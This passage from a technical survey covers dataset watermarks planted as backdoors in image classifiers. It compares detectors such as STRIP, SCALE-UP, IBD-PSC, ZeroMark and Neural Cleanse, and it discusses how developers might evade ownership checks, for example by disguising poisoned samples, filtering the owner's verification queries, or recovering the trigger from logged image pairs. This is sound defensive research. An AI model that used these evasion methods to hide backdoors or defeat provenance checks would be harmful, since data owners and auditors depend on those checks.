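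One technique is to add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the CIFAR-10 example, the owner would stamp another 500 pictures of ships, frogs and so on without changing their labels. The white square then no longer guarantees the label "dog", so the network relies on it less and on the rest of the picture more. As a result, the stamped pictures labelled "dog" move less far from real dogs. The other technique is to use a weaker version of the trigger in the training data than at test time. This leaves a fainter trace in the training pictures, and the full trigger still sets off the backdoor.

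The disguise worked well against the detectors of its time. In Lin and colleagues' test, activation clustering fell from 43% on the ordinary overlay to 21% on the disguised one, and spectral signatures fell from 58% to 16%. SCAn missed the class on all three of Yang and colleagues' datasets. SCR still found more than 98% of the disguised pictures on each dataset, at false-positive rates between 0.3% and 3.6%, so a smaller separation remains. The disguise also has drawbacks for the owner, because cover samples double the number of stamped pictures in the example and work against the association that the owner's test depends on.

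### What the flagged pictures contain

A detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate is good by the standards of the two tables, but only about 15% of the pictures it flags in the CIFAR-10 example carry the trigger. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flagged pictures to carry the trigger.

Searching only the right class helps more than most improvements to the score. The "dog" class contains the 500 marked pictures and 5,000 real dogs, so the same detector flags 450 marked pictures and 250 clean ones there.

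| Procedure on the CIFAR-10 example | Marked pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Marked share of flagged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 5% detector on the whole dataset | 450 | 2,475 | 15% |
| The same detector on the "dog" class only | 450 | 250 | 64% |
| SCR at its measured rates for a 1% patch | 491 | 505 | 49% |
| Spectral signatures on every class, at best | 500 | 7,000 | 7% |

The last row assumes the searcher correctly sets the limit at 500 pictures, so the method removes 750 from each of the ten classes. SCR does better largely because it screens the classes first. When Yang and colleagues turned the screening off, SCR's average false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 2% to 47%. With screening on, SCR flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of their three datasets, which makes it more useful than the older methods for deciding whether a dataset has a watermark.

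A developer who wants to strip out the watermark needs to find nearly all the watermarked pictures, while someone who only wants to see the trigger can miss far more. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, a one-pixel trigger stopped working when only around 64 pictures were poisoned, but with 125 it succeeded 63% of the time. That is well above the roughly 33% that Li and colleagues' ownership test requires with 100 pairs. If a detector found three quarters of 500 such pictures, the 125 left would be enough for the owner to still verify the watermark.

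## Can a deployed model catch the owner's verification queries?

A developer who never searched the training data gets another chance to find the trigger when the owner tests the finished model. In Li and colleagues' test, the owner sends 100 clean pictures and a stamped copy of each, usually to a server that the suspected developer runs. *ZeroMark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is safe only if the owner tests once and nobody studies the queries. But a developer can log every query and update the model so that the owner has to test again. Once the developer knows the pattern, they can remove it from the model or from later queries.

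The matched pairs give away the most. The stamping formula x' = (1 − m)x + m·t has two unknowns at each pixel, m and t, so two pairs are enough to solve it. Subtracting one stamped picture from the other eliminates t:

m = 1 − (x'₁ − x'₂)/(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in one clean picture and 200 in another, and 131 and 211 in the stamped copies. Then m = 1 − 80/100 = 0.2, and substituting this into the formula gives t = 255, a faint white overlay. If the two clean pictures have the same brightness at some pixel, another pair will give the values there. The model's answers to the stamped pictures reveal the target label, which completes the recovery.

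But the developer first has to notice the owner's queries among everyone else's, and a careful owner can spread the pairs over different accounts and days. Most detectors therefore examine one query at a time and estimate whether it contains a trigger. Some services may run these detectors to stop attackers, and *Dataset ownership verification with invisible backdoors* warns that this can also disable the owner's watermark.

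### Blending the query with other pictures

A strong trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. If we blend a picture of a ship with one of a frog, a network will usually be unsure what it is looking at. If the ship has the white square in its corner, the network may still be certain that the blend is a dog. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this into a test:

1. Blend the query with each of N clean pictures, typically 100.
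2. Run the blends through the network and record the class probabilities.
3. Calculate the average entropy, a measure of the network's uncertainty.
4. Flag the query if the average is below a threshold.

The score is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for blend n. With ten classes, H ranges from 0, when the network is certain about every blend, to 3.32, when it considers all ten classes equally likely. Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't check whether the blends all get the same label. A network that confidently called one blend a dog and the next a frog would also score close to 0.

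STRIP sets its threshold using only clean pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean pictures averaged a score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a threshold of 0.28 gave a false-positive rate of 1%. The highest score among 2,000 stamped pictures was below 10⁻⁸, so STRIP missed none. The hardest trigger in the main tests was a nine-pixel square on MNIST digits. STRIP missed 1.85% of the stamped digits at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.75% at a rate of 3%. The check is also quick. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough and took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

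STRIP can detect a trigger only if it survives the blend. Gao and colleagues also tested a cartoon laid over the whole picture at 30% opacity. The lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest stamped score was 0.0024, so a threshold could separate the two groups perfectly, but the margin was narrow. They concede that STRIP may miss triggers that work only on certain classes of picture.

### Brightening the picture or amplifying the network

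*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li et al., 2023), an earlier paper by the same two lead authors as *ZeroMark*, makes five copies of the query by multiplying every pixel by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping values at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label. A clean ship soon turns into a white blur and the network changes its label, while a stamped ship tends to remain a "dog". The method needs only the predicted labels, and it slows predictions by about 5% if the server processes the copies together.

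On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an AUC of 0.97 for a small patch trigger and 0.92 for slight warping. STRIP scored 0.48 on the warping trigger, no better than chance. When only 0.4% of the training data was poisoned, the trigger set off the backdoor less than 70% of the time, but SCALE-UP's AUC was still above 0.95 for the stamped pictures that set it off and above 0.8 for all stamped pictures.

Guo and colleagues defeated their own detector, cutting its AUC to 0.467, by adding a term to the training objective that stops brightened triggers from working. A dataset owner can't do this directly because the developer chooses the training objective.

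*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a weakness in the brightening. Tripling the brightness turns every pixel above 85 white, so a white square can disappear into the background. Clean pictures made up mostly of black and white pixels barely change, so they keep their labels and look suspicious.

IBD-PSC amplifies some of the network's parameters and leaves the picture unchanged. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which use learned parameters to rescale the signals passing through them. IBD-PSC multiplies these parameters by 1.5, starting from the last layer and moving backwards until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean pictures. It builds five such networks, each with one more amplified layer than the one before, and averages their confidence in the label the unmodified network predicted. If the average is above 0.9, it flags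 the query. This requires access to the weights, which a developer testing queries to their own model has.

The next table gives Hou and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are the false-positive rates, in percent, for clean pictures of the target class and of other classes, respectively.

| Trigger | STRIP, AUC | SCALE-UP, AUC | IBD-PSC, AUC | SCALE-UP, false positives | IBD-PSC, false positives |
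|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.931 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 72.7 / 29.0 | 0.2 / 1.9 |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.998 | 54.3 / 19.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.984 | 76.7 / 28.1 | 69.2 / 8.2 |
| Different pattern for each picture (ISSBA) | 0.364 | 0.942 | 1.000 | 93.9 / 20.7 | 17.2 / 0.6 |
| Spatial transformation (BATT) | 0.449 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 57.7 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 6.9 |

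SCALE-UP has a good AUC on the small patch, but it flagged 29% of ordinary clean pictures and 73% of clean pictures from the target class. In the running example, a service using it would reject most real photographs of dogs. With five copies, the score can take only six values, so there are few thresholds to choose from. Guo and colleagues noticed that some classes stay stable under brightening and corrected for this with clean examples of each class, but the correction raised the average AUC only from 0.928 to 0.933.

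IBD-PSC is much better overall, though it still flagged 69% of clean target-class pictures when the trigger was a slight warping of the image. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough amplification pushes any input to a backdoored network towards the target label. By that argument, clean dog pictures should keep the label "dog" and set off false alarms for every trigger. In most of the experiments, the network's confidence in that label fell instead, and Hou and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

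*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) extends the idea from classifiers to image generators. It tests each prompt by scaling the model's cross-attention layers, which connect the words to the picture. It flags the prompt if the resulting change in the model's response is too far from the typical change for harmless prompts.

### Filters against actual dataset watermarks

Those experiments used malicious backdoors with high success rates. Shao and colleagues tested three query filters against dataset watermarks, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. One was SCALE-UP, and the other two were general outlier tests that compare a query's features with those of clean images. The nearest-neighbour test flags a query that is far from its closest clean examples, and the support-vector test flags a query that falls outside a boundary learned around the clean examples.

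The table gives the watermark success rate followed by the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, both in percent. DVBW is Li and colleagues' watermark. UBW-P makes the model mislabel stamped pictures without favouring any one wrong label, and the domain watermark makes it correctly label unusual pictures that other models get wrong.

| Watermark | No filter | SCALE-UP | Nearest neighbour | Support vector |
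|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVBW | 100 / 86.6 | 81.0 / 77.9 | 99.6 / 83.2 | 1.8 / 85.7 |
| UBW-P | 87.4 / 87.3 | 87.6 / 79.4 | 90.0 / 83.9 | 87.4 / 86.6 |
| Domain watermark | 67.2 / 86.9 | 5.6 / 79.4 | 13.6 / 82.0 | 62.4 / 86.1 |

The support-vector filter cut DVBW's success rate from 100% to 1.79% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The ownership test then failed, with a p-value of 1. SCALE-UP left the success rate at 81%, far above the roughly 33% that the test needs with 100 pairs. This fits Hou and colleagues' results, in which SCALE-UP did worst on faint overlays like the DVBW trigger used here. But SCALE-UP nearly eliminated the domain watermark, while the support-vector filter barely affected it. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of watermark the data contains to choose the right filter.

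SCALE-UP blocked some clean queries, which lowered accuracy in the DVBW test from 86.58% to 77.91%. At least 8.7% of clean pictures must therefore have lost a correct answer. If the filter was equally likely to block pictures the model would have classified correctly and ones it would have misclassified, its false-positive rate was about 10%. It blocked only about 19% of stamped pictures, about twice the rate for clean ones. Under the same assumption, the false-positive rate was about 4% for the nearest-neighbour filter and 1% for the support-vector filter.

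The UBW-P results are harder to interpret. The support-vector filter left the success rate unchanged at about 87%, but this doesn't show whether the filter missed the queries or caught them. Any wrong label counts as a success for this watermark, so if the service gives a random label to a blocked query, that label will be wrong nine times out of ten and the owner's test will still pass. The developer could avoid this by refusing to answer blocked queries.

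Refusals might make the owner suspicious, especially if the service answers every clean picture but rejects its stamped copy. But they would be weak evidence that the model had learned from the dataset, because an outlier filter may reject a stamped picture for looking unusual even if the model has no backdoor.

### From a blocked query to a trigger

A filter can defeat the ownership test without revealing the trigger. Guo et al. and Hou et al. both say their detectors cannot recover trigger patterns. The detectors give each picture a single score, which doesn't show which pixels were responsible. A faint overlay trigger covers the whole picture, so even someone who knows a query contains the trigger may not be able to separate it from the original picture.

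The flagged queries are also mostly clean. Suppose the owner's 100 stamped pictures arrive among 100,000 ordinary queries. At the rates estimated above, the support-vector filter would flag about 98 stamped pictures and 970 clean ones. SCALE-UP would flag 19 stamped pictures and about 10,000 clean ones. The pictures flagged by the support-vector filter might be worth searching for a repeated pattern, but those flagged by SCALE-UP would be much harder to use.

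A developer who only wants to block the owner's verification doesn't need to search either collection. Someone who wants to recover the trigger could do better by looking for near-identical pairs in the query log, since two pairs contain enough information to solve for the pattern.

### ZeroMark: testing without sending the trigger

Guo and colleagues designed *ZeroMark* so that the owner never has to send a stamped picture. The owner instead sends pictures on the model's decision boundary, where the model scores two labels equally. In a watermarked model, adding some of the white square easily changes the label from "ship" to "dog". The gradient, which is the direction in which the "dog" score rises fastest, should therefore resemble the secret pattern. The owner can estimate this direction from labels alone and compare it with the pattern in private.

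The owner first finds the model's decision boundary by mixing a clean picture of a ship with one that the model labels "dog" until the label is about to change. Repeated small adjustments then move the mixture along the boundary to the point closest to the original ship.

**Step 2: estimate the gradient.** The owner adds slight random noise to the boundary picture many times and sends each noisy copy to the model. A copy that comes back as "dog" counts as +1 and any other as −1. The estimate is

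g ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i and sᵢ is its +1 or −1. If copies with a brighter corner usually come back as "dog", the corner will be positive in g.

In step 3, the owner calculates the cosine similarity between the gradient and the secret pattern within the trigger's area. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The owner then subtracts the gradient's average similarity to several random patterns, which removes similarity that any pattern would have. The owner repeats the process for other labels and uses a t-test to check whether the highest scores for the target label exceed the highest scores for the others by a chosen margin.

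The test uses the highest scores because most gradients are uninformative. In one experiment, about 74% of the target label's scores overlapped with those of other labels. Guo and colleagues use 500 pictures, but if the other 26% of scores stand out and the pictures are independent, 16 pictures give a more than 99% chance that at least one score will stand out.

Under their theorem, as the number of watermarked training samples grows without limit, the difference in direction between the gradient and the pattern shrinks towards zero with each adjustment in step 1. Making 100 times as many adjustments only lowers the guaranteed upper bound on the remaining difference by less than a factor of ten. Real models are far from this ideal. On CIFAR-10, the highest scores averaged 0.10 for a patch and 0.37 for a faint overlay, against about 0.03 for other labels. But the gap was consistent enough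 to give p-values of 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻⁶⁷. For clean models and models with a different watermark, the p-values were at least 0.74.

### Can someone recover the pattern from boundary queries?

Guo and colleagues measured how much of the trigger leaked by comparing their boundary pictures with stamped pictures. For a patch on CIFAR-10, their measure of shared information was 64.3 for ordinary verification queries, 18.1 for *ZeroMark* queries and 15.9 for clean pictures. For a faint overlay, the figures were 56.1, 24.4 and 19.7, so the *ZeroMark* queries leaked somewhat more of that trigger.

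These measurements treat each query separately, but a service can combine all the queries the owner sends. The theorem's proof also shows that, in the limit, the closest boundary picture differs from the original only in the trigger's area, where the difference is the trigger itself. A perfectly optimised query would therefore contain the pattern the method is supposed to hide. The measured leakage suggests that real queries stop well short of this, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have only experimental evidence, not proof, that a malicious user cannot recover the watermark.

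*ZeroMark* also tests the method against developers who alter the model. Further training had little effect, and pruning, which removes parts of the network, weakened the verification result only as it weakened the watermark. These tests cover attempts to remove the evidence, which a developer can make without knowing the trigger.

*ZeroMark* takes nearly 30 minutes to run a test on CIFAR-10, and it needs a fixed target label, so it can't verify UBW-P. It also produces long runs of almost identical images. A filter that checks one query at a time would miss this pattern, but a service that compares each customer's queries could detect it.

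### Where ZeroMark fails

In Shao and colleagues' tests, none of the three query filters stopped *ZeroMark*. Its p-value was 10⁻¹³⁷ with no filter and stayed below 10⁻¹²⁰ with each filter. *ZeroMark* also resisted forgery better than the other watermark tests in the benchmark.

A much simpler measure, adding random noise to the model's outputs, defeated the test. It raised the p-value to 1 and lowered accuracy only from 87.14% to 86.82%. This is probably because two labels are almost tied at the boundary, so a little noise can change which one the owner sees and make the estimated gradient meaningless. Stamped pictures are usually far from the boundary, and DVBW's ordinary test still had a 100% success rate with the same kind of noise. An owner who hides the trigger therefore loses much of the ordinary test's robustness.

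*ZeroMark* also failed against all five training-time defences that Shao and colleagues tried, including adversarial training and training with added privacy noise. In each case, the boundary test missed a backdoor that was still present, since stamped pictures produced the target label more than 95% of the time. On a transformer-based model trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the p-value was only 0.01 even with no attempt to evade the test.

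Even when *ZeroMark* works, it protects only the queries. If boundary gradients resemble the trigger, a developer can calculate those gradients from the model's weights before the owner sends any queries. Unlike the owner, though, the developer doesn't know which pattern to compare them with.

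## How is a trigger reconstructed from an image classifier alone?

Someone who has only the finished model can still search for its trigger. With the model's weights, a computer can calculate how a small change in any pixel would change the score for any label. It can then gradually build a change that makes the model give almost every picture the same label, such as "dog". This search for the input change that best explains a suspected backdoor is called trigger inversion. Most versions need ordinary pictures to try the changes on, but not the owner's dataset or queries.

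For every label, some change to pictures will make a classifier predict that label, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. For example, pasting a large frog over a ship will make any good network predict "frog". An inversion method therefore has to distinguish a planted trigger from other changes that push predictions towards a label.

### The label that is too easy to reach

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, looks for the target label by comparing how much pictures must change to be given each label. In the CIFAR-10 example, a square of nine white pixels makes the classifier label a ship "dog", because it learned to associate the square with that label during training. It learned no such association for "frog", so getting it to label every picture of something else "frog" means covering much more of each picture. If one label takes a far smaller change than the rest, it is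 probably the target label.

The search uses the stamping formula from the first section, but with the mask m and the pattern t unknown. For each candidate label y it looks for the m and t that minimise

ℓ(y, f((1 − m)x + m·t)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures x. Here f is the network and ℓ is its loss for the label y. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values over all pixels. The first term favours a stamp that works and the second a stamp that covers little. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the stamp keeps working on more than 99% of the pictures.

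1. Pick a candidate label and start with any mask and pattern.
2. Stamp a batch of clean pictures, calculate the total above, and shift every value in m and t slightly in the direction that lowers it.
3. Repeat until the total stops falling.
4. Do the same for every other label, which gives one mask and one pattern per label.
5. Check whether any mask is abnormally small.

Suppose the search on a ten-class model returns masks of size 20, 92, 95, 96, 98, 100, 101, 104, 107 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 79, 7, 4, 3, 1, 1, 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the median of those distances is 4.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives about 6.7. A mask's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number. The smallest mask has an index of 79/6.7, or about 11.8, far above the threshold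 of 2. The next smallest has an index of about 1.

The test uses medians because an extreme value barely moves them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask of size 20 would lie only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, because the mask itself inflates the standard deviation.

In this example, any mask smaller than about 86 would count as abnormal. A trigger whose smallest working mask had size 90 would have an index of 1.3, so the test would miss it. The test can also raise false alarms. If the mask sizes of clean labels followed a normal distribution, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. The test would then flag a clean model with ten labels about one time in five.

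### How close the reconstructed patch comes

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. The table compares the planted triggers with the reconstructed ones.

| Model | Planted mask size | Reconstructed mask size | Same place in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | Yes |
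| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 | Yes |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 | Yes |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 | Yes |
| Faces, square trigger tuned to certain neurons | 3,481 | 311.2 | No |
| Faces, text-and-symbol trigger tuned to certain neurons | 3,598 | 574.2 | No |

The first four backdoors came from poisoned training data, as dataset watermarks do. The reconstructed patches appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the white squares, although the ones for colour pictures contained many non-white pixels. The attackers behind the last two backdoors built their triggers to excite particular neurons and didn't need the original training set. For those two, the search found a much smaller patch elsewhere in the picture.

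All six reconstructions set off the backdoor more than 97.5% of the time, so the success rate doesn't show which ones resemble the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues say reconstructions differ from the planted trigger because the network may not learn its exact shape and colour, and because the penalty on mask size removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need. On PubFig, the reconstructed mask was only 30% the size of the planted one.

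The attackers poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, and each planted trigger was a solid patch with a single target label. These conditions make the triggers easier to recover.

On four of the six models, the method flagged only the target label. On YouTube Face, which has 1,283 labels, it also flagged 23 labels that were not targets. A normal distribution would put about 29 labels that far below the median, though the clean version of the same model had none. The search also takes longer when there are more labels. YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a full search of the largest face models would take up to 17 days. They cut the YouTube Face search to 1.3 hours by stopping it early and finishing it only for the most suspicious labels.

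### Large triggers and several triggers

A larger trigger needs a larger mask, which makes the target label look more like the others. On traffic signs, the method failed to detect white squares larger than 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture.

Faint overlays have the same problem. An overlay with a mask of 0.2 at every pixel of a 32×32 picture is hard to see, but its mask has a size of 205. If labels with no backdoor need masks of about 100, as in the worked example, the planted trigger's mask is twice as large as theirs. The search will then return a smaller pattern instead of the overlay, if one works. Several of Li and colleagues' dataset watermarks are overlays of this kind.

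The search fails in a different way when several triggers share one target label. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers, white squares in different positions. One run of the search found only one of them, because one small patch is enough to satisfy the formula. They trained the network to ignore that patch and searched again. After three rounds, each of the nine triggers worked less than 5% of the time. An owner who used nine triggers could still verify the watermark after a developer had found and removed only the first.

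The outlier test fails when many labels have backdoors, because small masks are then no longer unusual. This happened when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels had their own trigger. The reconstructed patches still resembled the planted ones, so a person looking through them could have spotted the triggers that the test missed.

### Starting from the neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which Liu and colleagues published in 2019, first looks for the neurons that carry the backdoor. It varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how each label's score changes. It flags any neuron that raises one label's score regardless of the image. ABS then searches for a small trigger that excites the flagged neuron and changes the others in its layer as little as possible, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible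 Defences* (2021) explains. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released code examines the ten neurons most likely to carry the backdoor and reports a backdoor if a reconstructed trigger works more than 88% of the time.

ABS needs only one clean picture per label. But *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that ABS depends on a single neuron activating the target label and on each label having only one trigger. According to *FaceHack* (2020), Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, with triggers covering at most 25% of the picture.

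In *Randomized Channel Shuffling*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues also look for concentrated signals. They found that a clean picture activates many of the parallel channels that carry information through a network's later layers, while a trigger activates only a few. They shuffle the connections between the last layers and measure how much each class's internal representation shifts. The target class's representation shifts abnormally. The method needs only the suspect training set, so it would suit a developer who has no trusted pictures. Its AUC was 0.331 to 0.640 higher than that of *Neural Cleanse*. Because an AUC can't exceed 1, *Neural Cleanse* must have scored 0.36 or less in at least one test, which is worse than guessing.

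### Triggers that are not patches

Some triggers change every pixel in a way that depends on the picture, such as a colour filter or a slight warp. No fixed m and t can describe them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore search among the network's internal activations. They observed that a trigger sets certain neurons to nearly the same values in every picture, while the other neurons go on varying with the content. In symbols, the activations a of triggered pictures lie close to the set

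H = {a : m·a = m·t}

where m now selects neurons instead of pixels and t holds the values they take.

Their method, FeatureRE, trains a small image-editing network to produce pictures whose activations lie close to such a set. FeatureRE limits how much the edit may change the picture, how much the selected neurons' activations may vary, and how many neurons may be selected. If the selected values produce the target label more than 80% of the time, it reports a backdoor. Its detection accuracy averaged 93% across four datasets and seven kinds of attack, including clean-label ones. Clean labels offer no direct protection because inversion examines what the network learned and does not use the training labels.

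A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, put the patches, filters and warps into one formula:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ converts the picture into another form, the mask m and pattern t act there, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the ordinary stamping formula. UNICORN learns φ and its inverse as two neural networks, along with m and t. It also requires the trigger to dominate the other features. To check this, it combines the activations that the trigger produces in one picture with the remaining activations from another, and the classifier must still predict the target label.

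UNICORN's triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight attacks, including filters and warping. This figure doesn't measure how closely they resembled the original triggers. When φ can vary, even a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine m and t uniquely. For example, doubling both φ(x) and t, and halving the input to φ⁻¹, gives exactly the same stamped picture with a different "pattern". FeatureRE and UNICORN both produce a program that applies the trigger, which is enough to set off a watermark. Comparing it with the owner's trigger would require comparing the altered pictures.

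BTI-DBF, published in 2024, first separates the features that the network uses for its normal task and then searches for a trigger among the rest. *BAN* (2024) describes the first step as finding a feature mask m that minimises

L(features kept by m) − L(features removed by m)

where L is the network's loss on the correct labels. The kept features should classify pictures well and the removed ones badly. The second step trains a generator to make pictures that stay close to the originals in the kept features and far from them in the others.

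The first step does not limit the size of the mask, so the easiest solution is to keep almost every feature. The classifier then works well with the kept features and badly with the removed ones because so few were removed, and the step fails to separate out the backdoor. *BAN* identifies this flaw and corrects it by constraining the mask's size.

BTI-DBF reconstructs some types of trigger better than others. In *REFINE* (2025), it reconstructed a small patch well, but its reconstruction of a blended overlay differed greatly from the planted pattern. *Checkerboard* (2026) gave it 5% of the clean data and tested it on a dense pattern that covers the whole picture. The network spread its predictions for the generated pictures almost evenly over all the classes, so the method had not found even a functional trigger.

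### Telling a trigger from a natural weakness

Even in a network without a backdoor, adding a small pattern to pictures can push most of them towards one label. These universal adversarial patterns are the main source of false alarms in inversion. They often exploit features the network learned from ordinary pictures of the class, such as fur texture for dogs.

*UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) removes those features before searching. For the label "dog", it retrains a copy of the network so that real dogs get a "dog" score no higher than the original network gives other animals and objects. It also keeps the copy's outputs for all other classes close to the original's and freezes the first 40% to 50% of the layers. The aim is a network that no longer recognises dogs but still responds to a white square. Fur and ears can no longer produce the label, so a small mask that still produces it probably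 uses the backdoor. UMA repeats this for every label.

UMA then tries each pattern on another network, which it trains quickly from scratch on clean pictures. If the pattern works on that network at least 30% of the time, UMA discards it, since a planted trigger shouldn't affect a network trained without it.

Zhao and colleagues tested UMA on 1,700 models, 1,000 of them backdoored. The table covers only the 1,000 models from a 2022 competition, half of which were backdoored. Each entry shows the false-positive rate / false-negative rate, in percent. The ABS results include Ex-Ray, an add-on that compares the trigger's features with those of the target class.

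| Training data | *Neural Cleanse* | ABS with Ex-Ray | UMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.6 / 68.0 | 12.0 / 87.2 | 12.0 / 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.4 / 24.8 | 0 / 100 | 20.0 / 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.8 / 37.6 | 0 / 100 | 12.8 / 7.2 |
| GTSRB | 46.4 / 19.2 | 0 / 100 | 12.8 / 9.6 |

UMA's average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.72 for Neural Cleanse and 0.52 for ABS with Ex-Ray. On the two datasets with ten classes, Neural Cleanse's false-positive rates were close to the one in five expected under a normal distribution.

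To make the backdoors hard to find, the competition's organisers kept each backdoored model's weights and features close to those of a clean model. Zhao and colleagues think this spread the backdoor over many neurons, which would explain why ABS missed nearly all the backdoors. A dataset owner can't control the weights and features this way, because the developer trains the model, so these figures probably understate how well inversion would detect an ordinary dataset watermark.

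The other 700 models are a closer match. They include backdoors made with large patches, reflections, filters, changes to a picture's frequencies, and combinations of natural features. On CIFAR-10, UMA had a false-positive rate of 6.4% and a false-negative rate of 14.8%. Removing the retraining and the transfer check, which left a search much like *Neural Cleanse*, raised these rates to 24% and 45.2%. On traffic signs, UMA's rates were 3.2% and 4.4%. These rates measure only how often models were misclassified as backdoored or clean. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how closely the reconstructed triggers resembled the planted ones.

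Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI programme's competitive rounds, especially in later phases as the models grew. Weight statistics were faster to compute but became less informative in large, complex networks. Inversion took much more computation, and a detector built for images often failed on language models without substantial rework. Because these rounds scored only detection, a team could do well with a reconstruction that looked nothing like the planted trigger.

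### Models without a fixed list of labels

Most of these methods go through the labels one by one. That doesn't work for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to any text a user supplies. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds the target label first. It constructs a universal adversarial pattern that makes the model misclassify pictures in general, without aiming at any label, and checks which labels the model then predicts more often. In a model with the target "mushroom", the frequency of that label rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

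The method then searches for a mask and pattern using a four-part formula. One part moves the stamped picture towards the word "mushroom", two keep it close to the original in appearance and internal representation, and one penalises mask size. The table shows how often the planted and reconstructed triggers produced the target label.

| Trigger | Planted, success (%) | Reconstructed, success (%) |
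|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 96.2 | 90.8 |
| Poisoned image encoder (BadEncoder) | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Attack designed for CLIP (BadCLIP) | 98.4 | 89.7 |

The result depends on how heavily the formula penalises large masks. Increasing that penalty tenfold cut the success rate of the reconstructed stripes from 76.4% to 0.05%, and reduced the patch's to 43.3%. The stripes cover the whole picture, so a search limited to small triggers can't reproduce them.

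Sun and colleagues explicitly seek a trigger that activates the backdoor, not a physical copy of the planted one. But they also show that reaching the target label isn't enough. After they retrained the models to resist the first, universal pattern, the planted triggers still worked 53% of the time on average, compared with 0.13% after retraining with the reconstructed triggers. The universal pattern also led to "mushroom", but by a different route through the network.

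### Measuring likeness to the planted trigger

Few papers measure how closely the reconstructed trigger resembles the planted one. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does, and it reports this resemblance separately from whether the backdoor is detected and whether the reconstructed trigger activates it. The paper starts from a failure of *Neural Cleanse* on face recognition, where the search tends to produce the target person's face instead of the trigger.

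*Isolate Trigger* trains a generator to produce whatever makes a picture look like its own class, then reverses the sign. This moves the picture away from that class without moving it towards any particular other class. In a backdoored model, such pictures change to the target label unusually fast, so the method doesn't have to search label by label.

*Isolate Trigger* locates the trigger by changing parts of the image and comparing the suspect network's response with that of a network trained on a small clean dataset. Subtracting the clean network's response from the suspect network's removes much of the ordinary sensitivity to faces or digits. The method then restricts the reconstructed pattern to locations where the difference is moderate, assuming that the largest differences still come from natural features and the smallest are noise.

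In the next table, "detected" is the share of backdoored classes that the method identified, and "works" is how often the reconstructed trigger causes the misclassification. "Pixel difference" is the average difference from the planted trigger, so lower is better. It doesn't apply to a smile, which has no fixed pattern to compare.

| Trigger | *Neural Cleanse*, detected / works | *Isolate Trigger*, detected / works | *Isolate Trigger*, pixel difference |
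|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on digits | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Two patches on digits, one per target label | 0.89 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Stripes over whole digits | 0.11 / 0.30 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.229 |
| Patch on traffic signs | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.022 |
| Stripes over whole traffic signs | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.290 |
| Coloured square over faces | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.071 |
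| Smile | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | – |

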